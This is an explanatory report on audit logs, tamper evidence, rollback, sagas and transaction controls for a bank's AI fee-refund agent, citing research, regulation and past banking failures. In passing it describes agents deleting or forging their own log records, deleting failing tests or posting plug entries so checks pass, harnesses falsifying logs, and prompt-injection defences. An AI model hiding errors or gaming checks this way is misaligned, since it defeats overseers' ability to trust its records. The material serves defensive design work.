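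An agent's harness, the program that runs its model and tools, usually writes its log too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of one coding harness, then made the harness falsify the log in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified every time, but a second log, kept by a separate process that recorded the traffic between harness and model, exposed all 28 falsifications.

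A harness can also omit events from its log when nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left out tool calls in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one model. It rejected replies that broke its format and logged neither the replies nor the rejections. If the fee-refund agent's harness had the same flaw, the log might omit the failed requests that an investigator most wants to see.

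Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second log. When Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 logs, the model with the fewest false alarms flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another model flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the originals, and a human panel flagged 37% and 10%. In a separate test, a mechanical comparison with a second log, under rules fixed in advance, found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

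These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes. A second log can also contain false information. In one set of runs, the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the log of the model's traffic showed a pass. A separate record of the programs that had run exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. If a bank's harness gave the model a false fee schedule, a log of the model's traffic would likewise look consistent, and the bank would need a record from the system that supplied the schedule.

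### Completeness and reconciliation

Many designs for agent logs do not ensure that every event is recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) guarantees the integrity of the events it records but lists completeness as a non-goal. A buyer who sees the words "tamper-evident audit trail" could easily miss this limit.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a log written only by the party under audit can't establish that every action followed a policy. Suppose the fee-refund agent posts a day's authorised refunds plus one unauthorised refund, which its software leaves out of the log. The log and its hashes are identical to those the software would have produced if the agent had posted only the authorised refunds, so no test of the log alone can reveal the unauthorised one.

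Refuting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. If even one refund is missing from a complete record of approvals, the claim that a person approved every refund is false. To support the claim, the bank needs an independent record that would include any unapproved refund.

A bank already has such a record for postings, because the ledger's software, not the agent, writes it. Staff should match it with the log in both directions, as an auditor would. If a refund in the ledger has no matching log record, the log missed it, perhaps because it reached the ledger through another route. If a logged refund has no matching posting, the log record is either false or left over from a failure. Refusals never reach the ledger, so staff have to compare logged refusals with the complaints system.

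Zhao describes a hypothetical case where an agent's signed log lists three emails but the mail gateway delivered four. Nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account. A bank could have the same problem with an unexplained refund if its agent shares a clerk's login.

The refund tool should assign a sequence number to each request as it arrives, so that a jump from 2,717 to 2,719 points to a lost record. If the agent's software numbers only the events it logs, an omitted event leaves no gap.

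### Lodging hashes with another party

Suppose someone deletes the last 40 of the day's 4,000 records. The remaining 3,960 still form an unbroken chain with no missing numbers, so checking the chain won't reveal the deletion. If the refund tool also stores each log number with the posting, the ledger may refer to record 4,000 while the log stops at 3,960. The software should also end each day with a closing record that gives the total, so that a missing closing record is a warning.

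An administrator who controls the whole log can get around all of these safeguards by changing a record from January, recomputing the million hashes that follow and writing a new closing record. The computation might take a laptop about a second. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log run within the same organisation does not by itself remove the need to trust its operator.

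The bank can solve this by regularly giving the latest hash to someone the administrator doesn't control, such as the external auditor or a commercial time-stamping service. The 1992 paper on trees explains that to prove a document existed before a certain time, someone has to cause an event that depends on the document and that others can observe. Sending the document's hash to an auditor is such an event, and it reveals nothing about the customers. If the rebuilt log later produces a different hash for the same moment, comparing it with the auditor's copy reveals the change.

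The more often the bank lodges a hash, the fewer entries an administrator can rewrite unnoticed. With hourly lodging, up to 500 of the agent's entries are unprotected at any time. Lodging every five minutes reduces that to about 42 and adds almost no overhead, since each message is so small. Most of the necessary technology is old. *NovaFabric* (2026), for example, seals the records of an agent's run with a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log.

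A lodged hash can show that somebody changed the log but can't restore its original contents, so the bank also needs a write-once copy that a different team controls. The bank also has to check the log against the lodged hashes. An automatic nightly check is enough if its warnings go to people who don't administer the log.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can delete or edit its own log can hide a mistake, whether deliberately, through a misunderstanding or because of a planted instruction. The agent shouldn't be able to add records either, because it could log a check it never made. The refund tool, the checkpoint and the ledger should each record their own actions, using credentials the agent doesn't hold. One of them can copy the agent's stated reasons into the log, labelled as the agent's account.

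The refund tool should log each proposed refund before posting it, and log the result afterwards. If it posted first and crashed before writing to the log, the money would move without a record. It should also post a refund only if the proposal has been logged successfully. Otherwise anyone who could make logging fail, for example by filling the log's disk, could make unrecorded refunds. A broken log would therefore stop all refunds, which is acceptable because a fee refund can usually wait an hour.

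People need similar limits. The *Logging Policy* of TalTech, an Estonian university, forbids giving even privileged users the right to delete or disable logs of their own activity, where technically feasible. A bank can normally meet this standard by having a separate team run the log. The agent's developers may need to read the log but have no good reason to change it.

### A proof of log integrity and its assumptions

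Software can also be designed so that no change happens without a log record. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Aaron Sterling, June 2026) proves this for one kind of agent system. A human expert first writes an ontology, a structured description of a field's objects, processes and rules. A language model then uses it to derive the agents' roles and the rules that must always hold, such as a limit on total spending.

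The agents can only propose changes. A central program, which Sterling calls the meta-agent, works out the state each change would produce and tests it against every rule. It approves the proposal, rejects it or passes it to a person. It handles one proposal at a time, so if two agents sharing a $100,000 budget request $45,000 and $60,000, it approves one and rejects the other. The same design would enforce the fee-refund agent's hourly ceiling.

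The theorem on log integrity guarantees that every decision by the central program adds exactly one record, which contains the action, the time and the outcome. If a proposal is rejected or escalated, the record also includes the rule it failed. No other step adds to the log, and no step changes an earlier record.

A bank would have to check several assumptions before relying on it:

- **The rules are right.** The system enforces a badly written rule as faithfully as a good one.
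- **The code matches the mathematics.** Sterling warns that real software has bugs and recommends a further layer of monitoring.
- **Every change goes through the central program.** A second route to the ledger would bypass the log.
- **Nobody edits the stored log from outside.** The theorem covers the system's own steps, and these don't include an administrator opening the file.
- **Information from outside is accurate.** Recording it faithfully is the job of other software, which the proof doesn't cover.

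In the version with human review, all activity also stops while a person decides an escalated case. At 500 entries an hour, a ten-minute decision would delay about 83 refunds. A bank could perhaps freeze only the account in question if no rule linked it to other accounts. It would need to extend the proof to cover freezing a single account.

Sterling says that a language model generated about 90% of the proof appendix, and that he found errors in earlier versions. The log theorem is fairly easy to check by hand, because each rule of the system either adds one record or leaves the log unchanged. He has applied the design to healthcare billing and the disclosure of security flaws, but not to a bank ledger. For a bank, the proof would show that the design records approved changes in the log, and the hash chain would protect those records afterwards.

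### What the law requires

None of the main legal requirements calls for a hash chain, and they bind different firms:

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4(f) | US broker-dealers that keep records electronically | Write-once storage, or an audit trail that lets the firm recreate the original |
| Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, Article 12 | EU financial firms under the full DORA rules | Protection of logs against tampering and deletion, and detection of failed logging |
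| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems | Automatic recording of events, and retention for at least six months |

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 17a-4(f) in 1997, when firms stored records on optical disks. Until 2023, the rule required firms to keep electronic records in write-once storage. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains why the agency added an alternative. Firms worked from live systems that changed with every transaction, and many kept a separate write-once copy only to satisfy the rule. These copies were "snapshots" and were harder to search. The investment firm Fidelity told the SEC that examiners typically asked for data from the live systems instead.

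Broker-dealers had to comply with the amended rule from 3 May 2023. A firm that chooses the audit-trail alternative may change a record but must be able to recreate the original. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) sets out what the trail must contain:

1. every modification and deletion
2. the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes a record
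3. the identity of the individual responsible, if applicable
4. anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original

The rule covers a banking group's broker-dealer but not its deposit ledger. The SEC did not apply the equivalent technical requirements to swap dealers that have a banking regulator, to avoid conflicts with that regulator's rules. A bank can still use the four items as a sensible minimum for the fee-refund agent, with the agent's identifier in place of an individual's.

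Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 is the rule most likely to bind an EU bank with such an agent. It requires firms to log events in access control, changes to systems, computer operations and network traffic, in enough detail to detect anomalous activity. Firms must protect these logs in storage, in transit and, where relevant, in use. The article leaves the technique to the firm, so an examiner would have to judge whether the firm's choice is adequate. An append-only log under one administrator's control is probably inadequate for an agent that can post £800,000 in a day.

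The AI Act is less demanding about tampering. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, partly so that firms can monitor them in use. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, including the times of each use and the people who verified a match. Providers (Article 19) and the organisations using their systems (Article 26) must retain the logs they control for at least six months. Banks may keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and the fee-refund agent probably falls outside them. Zhao notes that technical standards on logging were close to final in September 2026.

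### Erasing personal data

European and UK data-protection law lets people ask a firm to erase their personal data in some circumstances, and forbids firms from keeping it longer than they need it. If the bank deletes a complaint from a hash chain, the remaining records fail verification, and a legitimate erasure looks the same as tampering.

A firm may refuse to erase data it is legally required to keep or needs for a legal claim, which resolves part of the conflict. A bank can therefore usually keep the posting and its approval, but may struggle to justify keeping the full text of a complaint for as long.

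The usual technical answer is to store the complaint separately, as Shah and Kathrotia suggest, and keep only its hash in the chain. The bank can later destroy the encrypted text or its key. In *aiAuthZ*, the software never deletes the record. When the retention period ends, it clears the encrypted text, marks the record as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain as a new event. The hashes still match afterwards because they cover a fingerprint of the text and the decision.

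This method doesn't erase a complaint if a backup still holds the unencrypted text, or the key to an encrypted copy. The hash of the complaint has to be keyed, or someone could work out a short message from it by guessing. Write-once storage won't let the bank delete anything early, so the bank has to encrypt each complaint before storing it there and keep the key somewhere else, where the bank can destroy it.

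The bank should never send personal data to the outside party that holds the hashes. The risk is greatest with a public blockchain, because the bank could never remove the data. For this reason, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends keeping sensitive records off the chain and storing only their hashes there.

The remaining records also eventually reach the end of their retention period. The bank can then delete a whole month at once without breaking the rest of the chain. If it deletes January, for example, it keeps January's last hash as the starting value for checking February.

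## What can be undone after a wrong entry

How much the bank can undo depends on how far the effects of a wrong entry have spread. The ledger's software can cancel an unfinished posting completely. If a refund goes to the wrong customer and they spend it, the bank can only correct its records and ask for repayment, even if it can prove the mistake from a sound audit log.

### Six actions that people call rollback

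Engineers, accountants and payments staff all talk about rolling something back, but they may mean any of these:

| Action | Who can do it | Until when | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort a database transaction | The ledger's software, automatically | Until the transaction commits, usually a fraction of a second | Nothing in the accounts |
| Restore a backup | Database administrators | As long as the bank keeps the backup | Payments that have left the bank, with no record of them in the ledger |
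| Post a reversing entry | Operations staff, or a program with a mandate for it | At any time | Both entries, and the effects of any spending |
| Compensate for an outside effect | Staff who deal with the person affected | At any time, though it helps less as time passes | The original effect, such as a letter the customer has read |
| Recall a payment | The paying bank | Until the payment is final; after that, only with the recipient's consent or a court order | The original payment, and a second one if the recipient repays |
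| Reinstall earlier software or an earlier model | The engineers who run the agent | As long as the old version is available | Every entry the faulty version posted |

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. The two sides of a £35 refund form one transaction, so if the server crashes between the debit and the credit, the database discards the debit when it restarts. The transaction commits when both sides are safely stored, and from then on the database treats it as permanent.

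Aborting a transaction helps only with faults that the software detects before the commit. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) discusses transactions that a database commits "erroneously", meaning that the system detects no fault and the reason to undo them emerges later. A refund to the wrong customer is one example, because it balances and may pass every check.

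Reinstalling an earlier model stops further mistakes but does not change any balances. If the bank releases a faulty version at nine and removes it at noon, the agent may have posted 1,500 entries in between, and staff still have to find and correct the wrong ones.

### A £200 refund to the wrong customer

Suppose the agent attaches the wrong fee's reference to a complaint, so that a £200 refund goes to a woman whom the bank owes nothing. Her balance was £0. She sees the money and sends £150 of it to an account at another bank by instant payment. Staff then discover the mistake, reverse the refund and pay the right customer:

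| Step | Debit | Credit | Her balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent posts the wrong refund | Fee income £200 | Her deposit £200 | £200 |
| 2. She sends £150 to another bank | Her deposit £150 | Settlement account £150 | £50 |
| 3. Staff post the reversing entry | Her deposit £200 | Fee income £200 | −£150 |
| 4. Staff refund the right customer | Fee income £200 | His deposit £200 | −£150 |

The settlement account holds the money the bank uses to pay other banks, so the £150 credit in step 2 reduces what the bank has.

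After step 4, every entry balances, fee income is correct and the right customer has his refund, but the bank is still £150 short. The woman owes it £150, which counts as an asset but is worth only what she repays. If she never pays, the bank records a £150 loss and clears her account, and the ledger is still correct.

In English law, someone who receives money by mistake generally has to repay it. They may have a defence if they spent the money in good faith and would not have spent it otherwise.

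The reversing entry can also cause harm, because it gives her an overdraft she never asked for. Unless staff intervene, other programs may charge her interest or refuse her next direct debit. The bank can avoid this by taking back only the £50 that is still there and recording the rest in a separate account for money it hopes to recover:

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Her deposit | £50 | |
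| Amounts to recover | £150 | |
| Fee income | | £200 |

Her balance then returns to £0, and staff can agree a repayment plan with her. Both versions leave the books correct, but this one is fairer to a customer who did not cause the mistake.

The fee-refund agent should not be able to post reversing entries. Its mandate covers payments to customers, while a reversing entry takes money from them. If it wrongly decided that its earlier refunds were mistakes, it could overdraw thousands of customers' accounts in a day. A separate program should post the reversal, reading the accounts and amount from the original posting. It should also derive the idempotency key from that posting's reference, so that two members of staff can't both reverse the same refund.

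### Why restoring a backup makes things worse

Restoring a backup returns the whole ledger to an earlier state, so it removes every entry made since the backup along with the wrong one. If staff notice the £200 refund at three o'clock and restore the copy from noon, they also lose three hours of other entries, including salaries, card payments and up to 1,500 refunds by the agent, most of them probably correct.

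The £150 payment also disappears from the ledger, although the other bank has the money, so the restored ledger shows £150 in the settlement account that isn't there. The reversing entry did not cause this error.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) reproduced the problem on a small scale in *Can You Undo It?*. In one set of tests, a second writer changed a file after an agent had edited it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text exactly but erased the second writer's work. Merging the versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping changes had to wait until someone resolved them. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created could also erase a row someone else had since added. The database then looked just as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with the earlier state would not have revealed the loss.

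The bank could instead restore the noon copy and replay every later entry except the wrong one, but it must not send any outgoing payment a second time. The woman's £150 payment might fail in the replay, because without the refund her balance would be £0. Restoring and replaying makes sense if someone has destroyed or corrupted the ledger, but not for removing one bad entry.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

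- a full record of that state exists
- whoever is in charge already has the authority to write it back, without needing anyone else
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state

A posted refund meets the first condition, and bank staff may meet the second. The refund fails the third once the customer sees the £200 in her app.

### When a payment becomes final

The £150 is harder to recover than the £50 because of settlement finality, the legal point after which nobody can revoke a payment. Each payment system sets this point in its rules, and an instant payment leaves almost no time to cancel. The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 protects transfers in the systems it covers even if the bank that sent them becomes insolvent.

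Finality protects people who rely on the payment afterwards. The receiving bank lets its customer spend the £150 at once. If the sending bank could take it back the next day, the receiving bank would have to reclaim it from a customer who might already have paid someone else. A similar problem can occur in databases, where cancelling one transaction forces the database to cancel every transaction that used its results, then every transaction that used theirs. Korth and colleagues describe this as cascading aborts.

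Once a payment is final, a recall is only a request, which the recipient can refuse. If a customer uses £150 credited to her by mistake to pay rent that was due, her landlord has no reason to return it. She authorised the payment and he was entitled to the money, so the bank's claim is against her.

The recipient of a final payment may still have to repay it, because a payment can be final even when the recipient is not entitled to keep the money. If the bank wins its case, a court can order the recipient to send back an equal sum as a new payment.

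### Citigroup's Revlon payment

In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It mistakenly also sent them the outstanding principal, out of its own money, for a total of about $894 million. Three people had approved the transaction, and all of them misunderstood which settings in the loan software would keep the principal inside the bank.

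Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million. The transfers were already final, so the lawsuit that followed was about whether those lenders had to repay.

In February 2021, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled that Revlon's lenders did not have to return the money they had been sent by mistake. Under New York's discharge-for-value rule, a creditor who receives money it is owed may keep it if it had no notice of the mistake. Revlon owed the lenders this money, and the sums they received matched the debt to the cent.

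The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned that decision in September 2022. The loan was not due until 2023, so the lenders had no right to the principal yet. The court also found that the lenders should have asked questions, because Revlon was in serious financial trouble and had given no notice of early repayment.

Citibank therefore won, but it went without about $500 million for more than two years. Citigroup reversed its mistaken $81 trillion credit of 2024 within hours, although the error was about 90,000 times as large, because the money never left the bank. Recovery depended much less on the size of the error than on whether another party had the money.

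The Revlon appeal would not help the bank much in recovering the £150. A landlord who receives rent on the day it is due has a stronger claim to keep it than Revlon's lenders had, and an ordinary rent payment gives him no reason to suspect a mistake.

### Sagas and compensating steps

A refund can have effects other than entries and payments, such as a letter to the customer. If the agent writes to the wrong customer, the bank can't take the letter back, but it can send another to explain. The second letter is a form of compensation, a later action that makes up for an effect that can't be erased.

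Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, built a method around this idea. They were concerned with long jobs, such as producing a bank's monthly statements, which could lock records for hours and hold up everyone else. They proposed splitting a long job into a sequence of short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each with a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes:

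- **T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ**, if every step succeeds
- **T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁**, if the job has to stop after step j

The compensating steps run in reverse order. A fee refund could work like this:

| Step | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| T₁. Post the refund | C₁. Post a reversing entry |
| T₂. Recalculate the overdraft interest | C₂. Recalculate it without the refund |
| T₃. Mark the complaint as settled | C₃. Reopen it |
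| T₄. Send the letter | None |

If the third step fails, the system runs C₂ and then C₁ to compensate for the second and first steps. The last step needs no compensating step, because the saga is complete once it succeeds. The bank should therefore put the step that is hardest to undo last, here the letter. If staff discover a mistake after the saga has finished, they still need a way to correct all four steps.

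A compensating step must cancel the effect of the original step, not restore the old value. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of cancelling an airline seat, where the program must subtract one from the current number of reservations because other passengers may have booked or cancelled since. The same applies to the wrong £200 refund. Restoring the woman's old balance of £0 would ignore her £150 payment, and the bank would unknowingly forgive the debt. Subtracting £200 from her current balance of £50 gives the correct balance of −£150.

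Unlike an ordinary transaction, a saga lets other programs see the result of each step before the whole job is finished, so a customer may spend her refund before a later step fails. A compensating step can also fail, leaving the system unable to finish the job or cancel it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having a second version of the step ready, or asking a programmer to repair the failed one. They admit manual repair is inelegant, but it is practical.

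They also point out that the system needs the code for its compensating steps after a crash. If engineers respond to a fault by reinstalling last month's refund tool, they may remove the only program that can reverse a type of refund introduced this month. The bank should keep the programs that correct entries separate from the version of the agent that posts them.

Compensation may not return everything to the way it would have been. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have led the shop to reorder stock and add the customer to a mailing list. Cancelling the sale leaves those actions in place, and the shop has to decide whether to cancel them too. A bank has to make the same decision about statements and interest calculations that used a wrong balance.

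### Who chooses the compensating step?

An agent makes sagas harder because it chooses its own steps, so programmers may not know in advance what it will have to undo. Letting the model work out the remedy when something fails is risky. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for using prompts to find each tool's compensating operation, because the model may invent one. An agent that has just refunded the wrong fee is also a poor choice to decide how to correct the mistake.

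*CoAgent* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which reversal is built into the tools where possible. Before acting, a tool saves the information needed to reverse its action, and a separate script can then restore the earlier state. Tools for actions that can't be reversed, such as executing a payment, are labeled as irreversible. The surrounding software blocks them until agents ahead in the queue have committed their work.

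The fee-refund agent has only one tool that posts to the ledger, so its bank can pair that tool with a fixed reversal. The reversal still needs its own permissions and can itself fail, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes of compensating actions in general. For example, the debit may fail if the account is closed.

Most published work on agents offers little help with undoing a wrong entry. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback as the part of its design that current systems are furthest from supporting.

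### Four transaction systems for agents

Four papers from 2026 adapt database transactions to agents. All four separate what an agent proposes or tries from what takes lasting effect, but at different places.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts a program between the agent and its tools. When the agent changes a file, the program makes the change in a shadow copy that only the agent can see. When the agent sends a message or calls an outside service, the program holds the request in an outbox. At the end of the task, the program checks everything together, including where the information in each message came from. It then makes the changes permanent and releases the requests, or discards both.

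Checking the whole task can reveal a problem that checking each step separately would miss. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a log that contains a password and to send colleagues a summary, but the summary must not include the password.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) encloses the agent in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. All of the machine's connections to the outside pass through a monitor, so the monitor intercepts the effects of any script the agent writes as well as its tool calls. A written policy releases effects based on trusted information, blocks forbidden ones and defers the rest. Where possible, the agent continues as if the deferred effects had succeeded. A second language model or a person later decides whether to release them.

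*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) does not let the agent commit anything. The agent submits proposals to a fixed program, which checks them against declared rules and the current state and adds the accepted ones to an append-only log. Compensation adds a new record and never deletes the old one, so this design is the closest of the four to a ledger with reversing entries. The program also rejects repairs that only hide the evidence of a fault, such as deleting a software test because it fails. A similar rule could stop an agent from posting a £35 plug to make a reconciliation pass.

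Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, reinterpret the four guarantees that database engineers call ACID:

- **Atomicity:** a group of actions takes effect only if all the required ones succeed, and the system otherwise reverses or compensates for what it can.
- **Consistency:** the result satisfies the task and the evidence, even if the agent takes a different route each time.
- **Isolation:** agents working at once don't interfere with each other in invalid ways.
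- **Durability:** results and the evidence for them survive a failure.

The ACID-Agent system explores the data, runs code and checks the result. It keeps the work if the check passes, and otherwise discards it and tries again.

The tests differed too much for anyone to rank the systems:

| System | What the researchers tested it on | Main result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 45 risky workflows, including coding, office work and customer support | It stopped all 45 harmful effects; defences modelled on existing ones stopped 14 | Tasks took 22.7% longer with every approval granted |
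| KAIROS | 629 prompt injection cases in simulated applications | Successful attacks fell from 47.0% to 2.7% | 17.7% more text for models to process on ordinary tasks |
| Mnemosyne | Nine safety benchmarks, plus 80 proposals from live models | It committed no invalid proposals | 5.2% to 6.6% lower throughput |
| ACID-Agent | 104 data-science tasks | The score rose from 64.0% to 74.6%, compared with Claude Code using the same model | 22.8 coding steps per task, up from 9.4 |

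None of the tests involved a real bank ledger. The simulated applications for KAIROS included a banking application, in which no attack succeeded, but its accounts existed only in a computer's memory. The simulation therefore could not show what happens when a customer spends a mistaken credit or another bank refuses to return it.

Cordon's rollback test shows how much easier it is to undo changes to files than entries in a ledger. Chen and colleagues ran five scripted failures three times each. Cordon undid the damage in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the interrupted work could resume in all 15 trials. An ordinary restore command in Git, a tool for tracking versions of files, left a median of 73 differences behind, and the work could not resume in any trial. This is a strong result for files that only the agent is changing. But a customer's balance also changes whenever she uses her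 card, and the bank can't hold it constant while the agent finishes a task.

In one pilot of Mnemosyne, four live models proposed repairs to plans already under way, and the program rejected 16 of 40. But Chang and Geng say it can't detect a hazard that its rules omit. For example, it would allow a refund to the wrong customer if no rule linked the complaint to the account.

The program rejects a compensation that would leave later records depending on something no longer in effect. If a bank declared that the woman's £150 payment depended on the £200 refund, the program could block the entry reversing the refund. The approach of Korth and colleagues suits a ledger better here because it leaves the payment in place and accepts that the final state will differ from the original.

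ACID-Agent is the least relevant to posting. Its checks rely partly on a small language model's confidence in a piece of work, which is a reasonable basis for retrying an analysis but not for releasing money.

### Holding effects until the checks pass

Cordon and KAIROS both hold an outside effect until it passes its checks, because nobody can reliably reverse it. A bank can apply the same rule without buying either system. A fee refund has an outside effect once the customer can spend the money, so the bank can keep the refund in a queue, or post it and temporarily block the funds.

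A hold reduces how much customers can spend before the bank notices a fault. If the bank cancels everything still on hold when it stops the agent, the formula for exposure becomes:

**spendable exposure = cap per entry × entries per hour × (hours until detection − hours on hold)**

The result is zero if the hold lasts at least as long as detection takes. With a £200 cap, 500 entries an hour and three hours until detection, the effect is:

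| Hold | Refunds waiting at any time | Spendable exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | £300,000 |
| 30 minutes | 250 | £250,000 |
| 1 hour | 500 | £200,000 |
| 3 hours | 1,500 | £0 |

A short hold therefore achieves little if detection is slow, and nothing unless staff or a program checks the refunds before it ends. A program might compare the hour's total with that of a normal hour, and staff might examine a random sample.

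The drawback of a hold is that a customer waiting for £35 may miss a payment, and the bank can't fully make up for that by correcting her interest. Still, an hour's hold is usually short compared with the time it takes to settle a complaint, so it is much easier to justify for refunds than for instant payments. The bank can also release refunds at once when fixed code has confirmed the error from the fee schedule, and hold only those that depend on the agent's judgement.

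Human approval makes the delay longer and less predictable. The 22.7% increase for Cordon reflects approvals that, judging by its timings, took only about 12 seconds each. A clerk who needs two minutes to check a refund would take ten times as long.

Holding an effect can also confuse the agent. Hempel and colleagues found that, in a set of open-ended tasks, those that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Refusing every doubtful effect outright was worse, cutting the completion rate on the 97 ordinary tasks in their main tests from 85.1% to 42.7%.

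KAIROS can discard a held effect but can't remove it from the agent's memory, so the monitor has to notify the agent of the refusal. Without this notice, the fee-refund agent might tell a customer that her money had arrived when the bank had cancelled the refund. The bank should therefore hold the letter to the customer with the refund and release them together.

### Does reversibility make approval unnecessary?

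Someone could object that prior approval is a waste of time for any action the bank can reverse. If the agent credits the wrong account, staff can post a reversing entry, and reviewing every refund in advance costs far more than correcting the few that are wrong. MAS's SAFR design and JPMorgan Chase's letter both treat reversibility as a factor in how strictly an action should be controlled.

The objection is right that reversibility should affect how much human review the bank pays for. Let e be the share of refunds that are wrong, c the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, u the share of the money that the bank would otherwise fail to recover, and A the amount of the refund. If only the money matters, review is worth its cost when:

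**e × c × u × A > cost of one review**

Suppose a two-minute review costs 67p, 1% of refunds are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of errors and the bank loses half the value of each wrong refund. Review would then pay for itself only on refunds above about £220, which is more than the agent's cap. The bank would lose money by reviewing ordinary £35 refunds.

In fraud cases, u is close to 1, because a fraudster will move a mistaken credit within seconds, whereas an honest customer may leave it in her account. If 5% of a suspicious group of complaints are fraudulent, review is worth its cost for amounts above about £22. A bank that estimated its recovery rate from honest mistakes would set the threshold far too high for these complaints.

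The bank also has to discover an error before it can reverse it. A customer wrongly credited with £200 has little reason to report it, and the customer who was owed the money may assume that the bank has rejected his complaint. Reversal can come too late even when the bank recovers all the money. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), which classifies software actions by how a system can recover from them, notes that a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it. A customer wrongly made overdrawn might miss a rent payment in the hour before staff correct her balance.

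It is also not always clear which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings on a five-level scale for 536 tools that agents can use. Sufi then reviewed a sample with help from an AI system. Of the 148 tools he rated, 75 kept the same rating, 67 moved to a more cautious level and 6 moved to a less cautious one. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might see the change. A bank that let its agent skip approval for "reversible" actions would have to settle those questions for each tool first.

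Waghmare and Sufi do not treat reversibility as a substitute for authorisation, and a bank shouldn't either. The refund tool should make its usual checks even when nobody reviews a £35 refund in advance. The checks take milliseconds, so being able to correct a mistake later is no reason to skip them.

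## Rehearsing rollback and shutdown

Even if a bank has a sensible procedure for correcting wrong entries, it can't know whether the procedure works until staff have carried it out under realistic conditions. Two failures in the summer of 2012 show why rehearsal matters. Neither involved AI, but in both, engineers removed software they thought was causing trouble and made the trouble worse.

### RBS, June 2012

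NatWest and Ulster Bank, both part of the RBS Group, shared one batch scheduler for their nightly account updates. On Sunday 17 June 2012, the group's engineers upgraded the scheduler from Version 1 to Version 2A, which was Version 2 with a patch.

According to the FCA's findings, the upgraded scheduler overloaded the mainframe on Monday night and several batches failed. Specialists re-ran them by hand, and the night's work finished. On Tuesday the engineers removed the upgrade. They had tested going back to Version 1 from Version 2, but not from Version 2A, and the patch had made 2A incompatible with Version 1. After the removal, many jobs never appeared in the queues.

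Staff reloaded the missing jobs by hand. By Wednesday morning they had nearly finished NatWest's batch, but not Ulster Bank's. By Thursday Ulster Bank was more than a day behind, so each day's processing began before the previous day's had finished, and the overlapping runs interfered with each other. NatWest's batches were stable again by 25 June, but Ulster Bank's scheduler did not fully recover until 10 July.

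The upgrade was faulty, but it had completed its only full night of work with help, so another night of manual re-runs might well have been safer than an untested removal. Even the test from Version 2 had been weak, because the engineers hadn't filled the queues with a normal volume and mix of jobs.

The group's internal auditors had come close to finding the problem in 2010, when they reviewed the procedures for removing scheduler changes. They couldn't fully test the controls because earlier removals had left too little documentation, and their final report didn't mention this. The group's continuity policy concentrated on the loss of an entire data centre, which is much less likely than a software failure.

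The FCA judged the staff's emergency response satisfactory, so a slow or careless reaction doesn't explain the long disruption. The banks paid about £70.3 million in redress to UK customers. The Bank of England's *PRA fines Royal Bank of Scotland, Natwest Bank and Ulster Bank* (2014) announced a £14 million penalty on top of the FCA's £42 million. RBS (2014) reported that it had run four separate schedulers since March of that year, which made it much less likely that one failure would affect several of its banks.

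### Knight Capital, August 2012

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how a router failed at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still had an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved that count to another part of the program and never retested the feature. The new code reused a flag, a setting attached to each order, that had previously turned Power Peg on.

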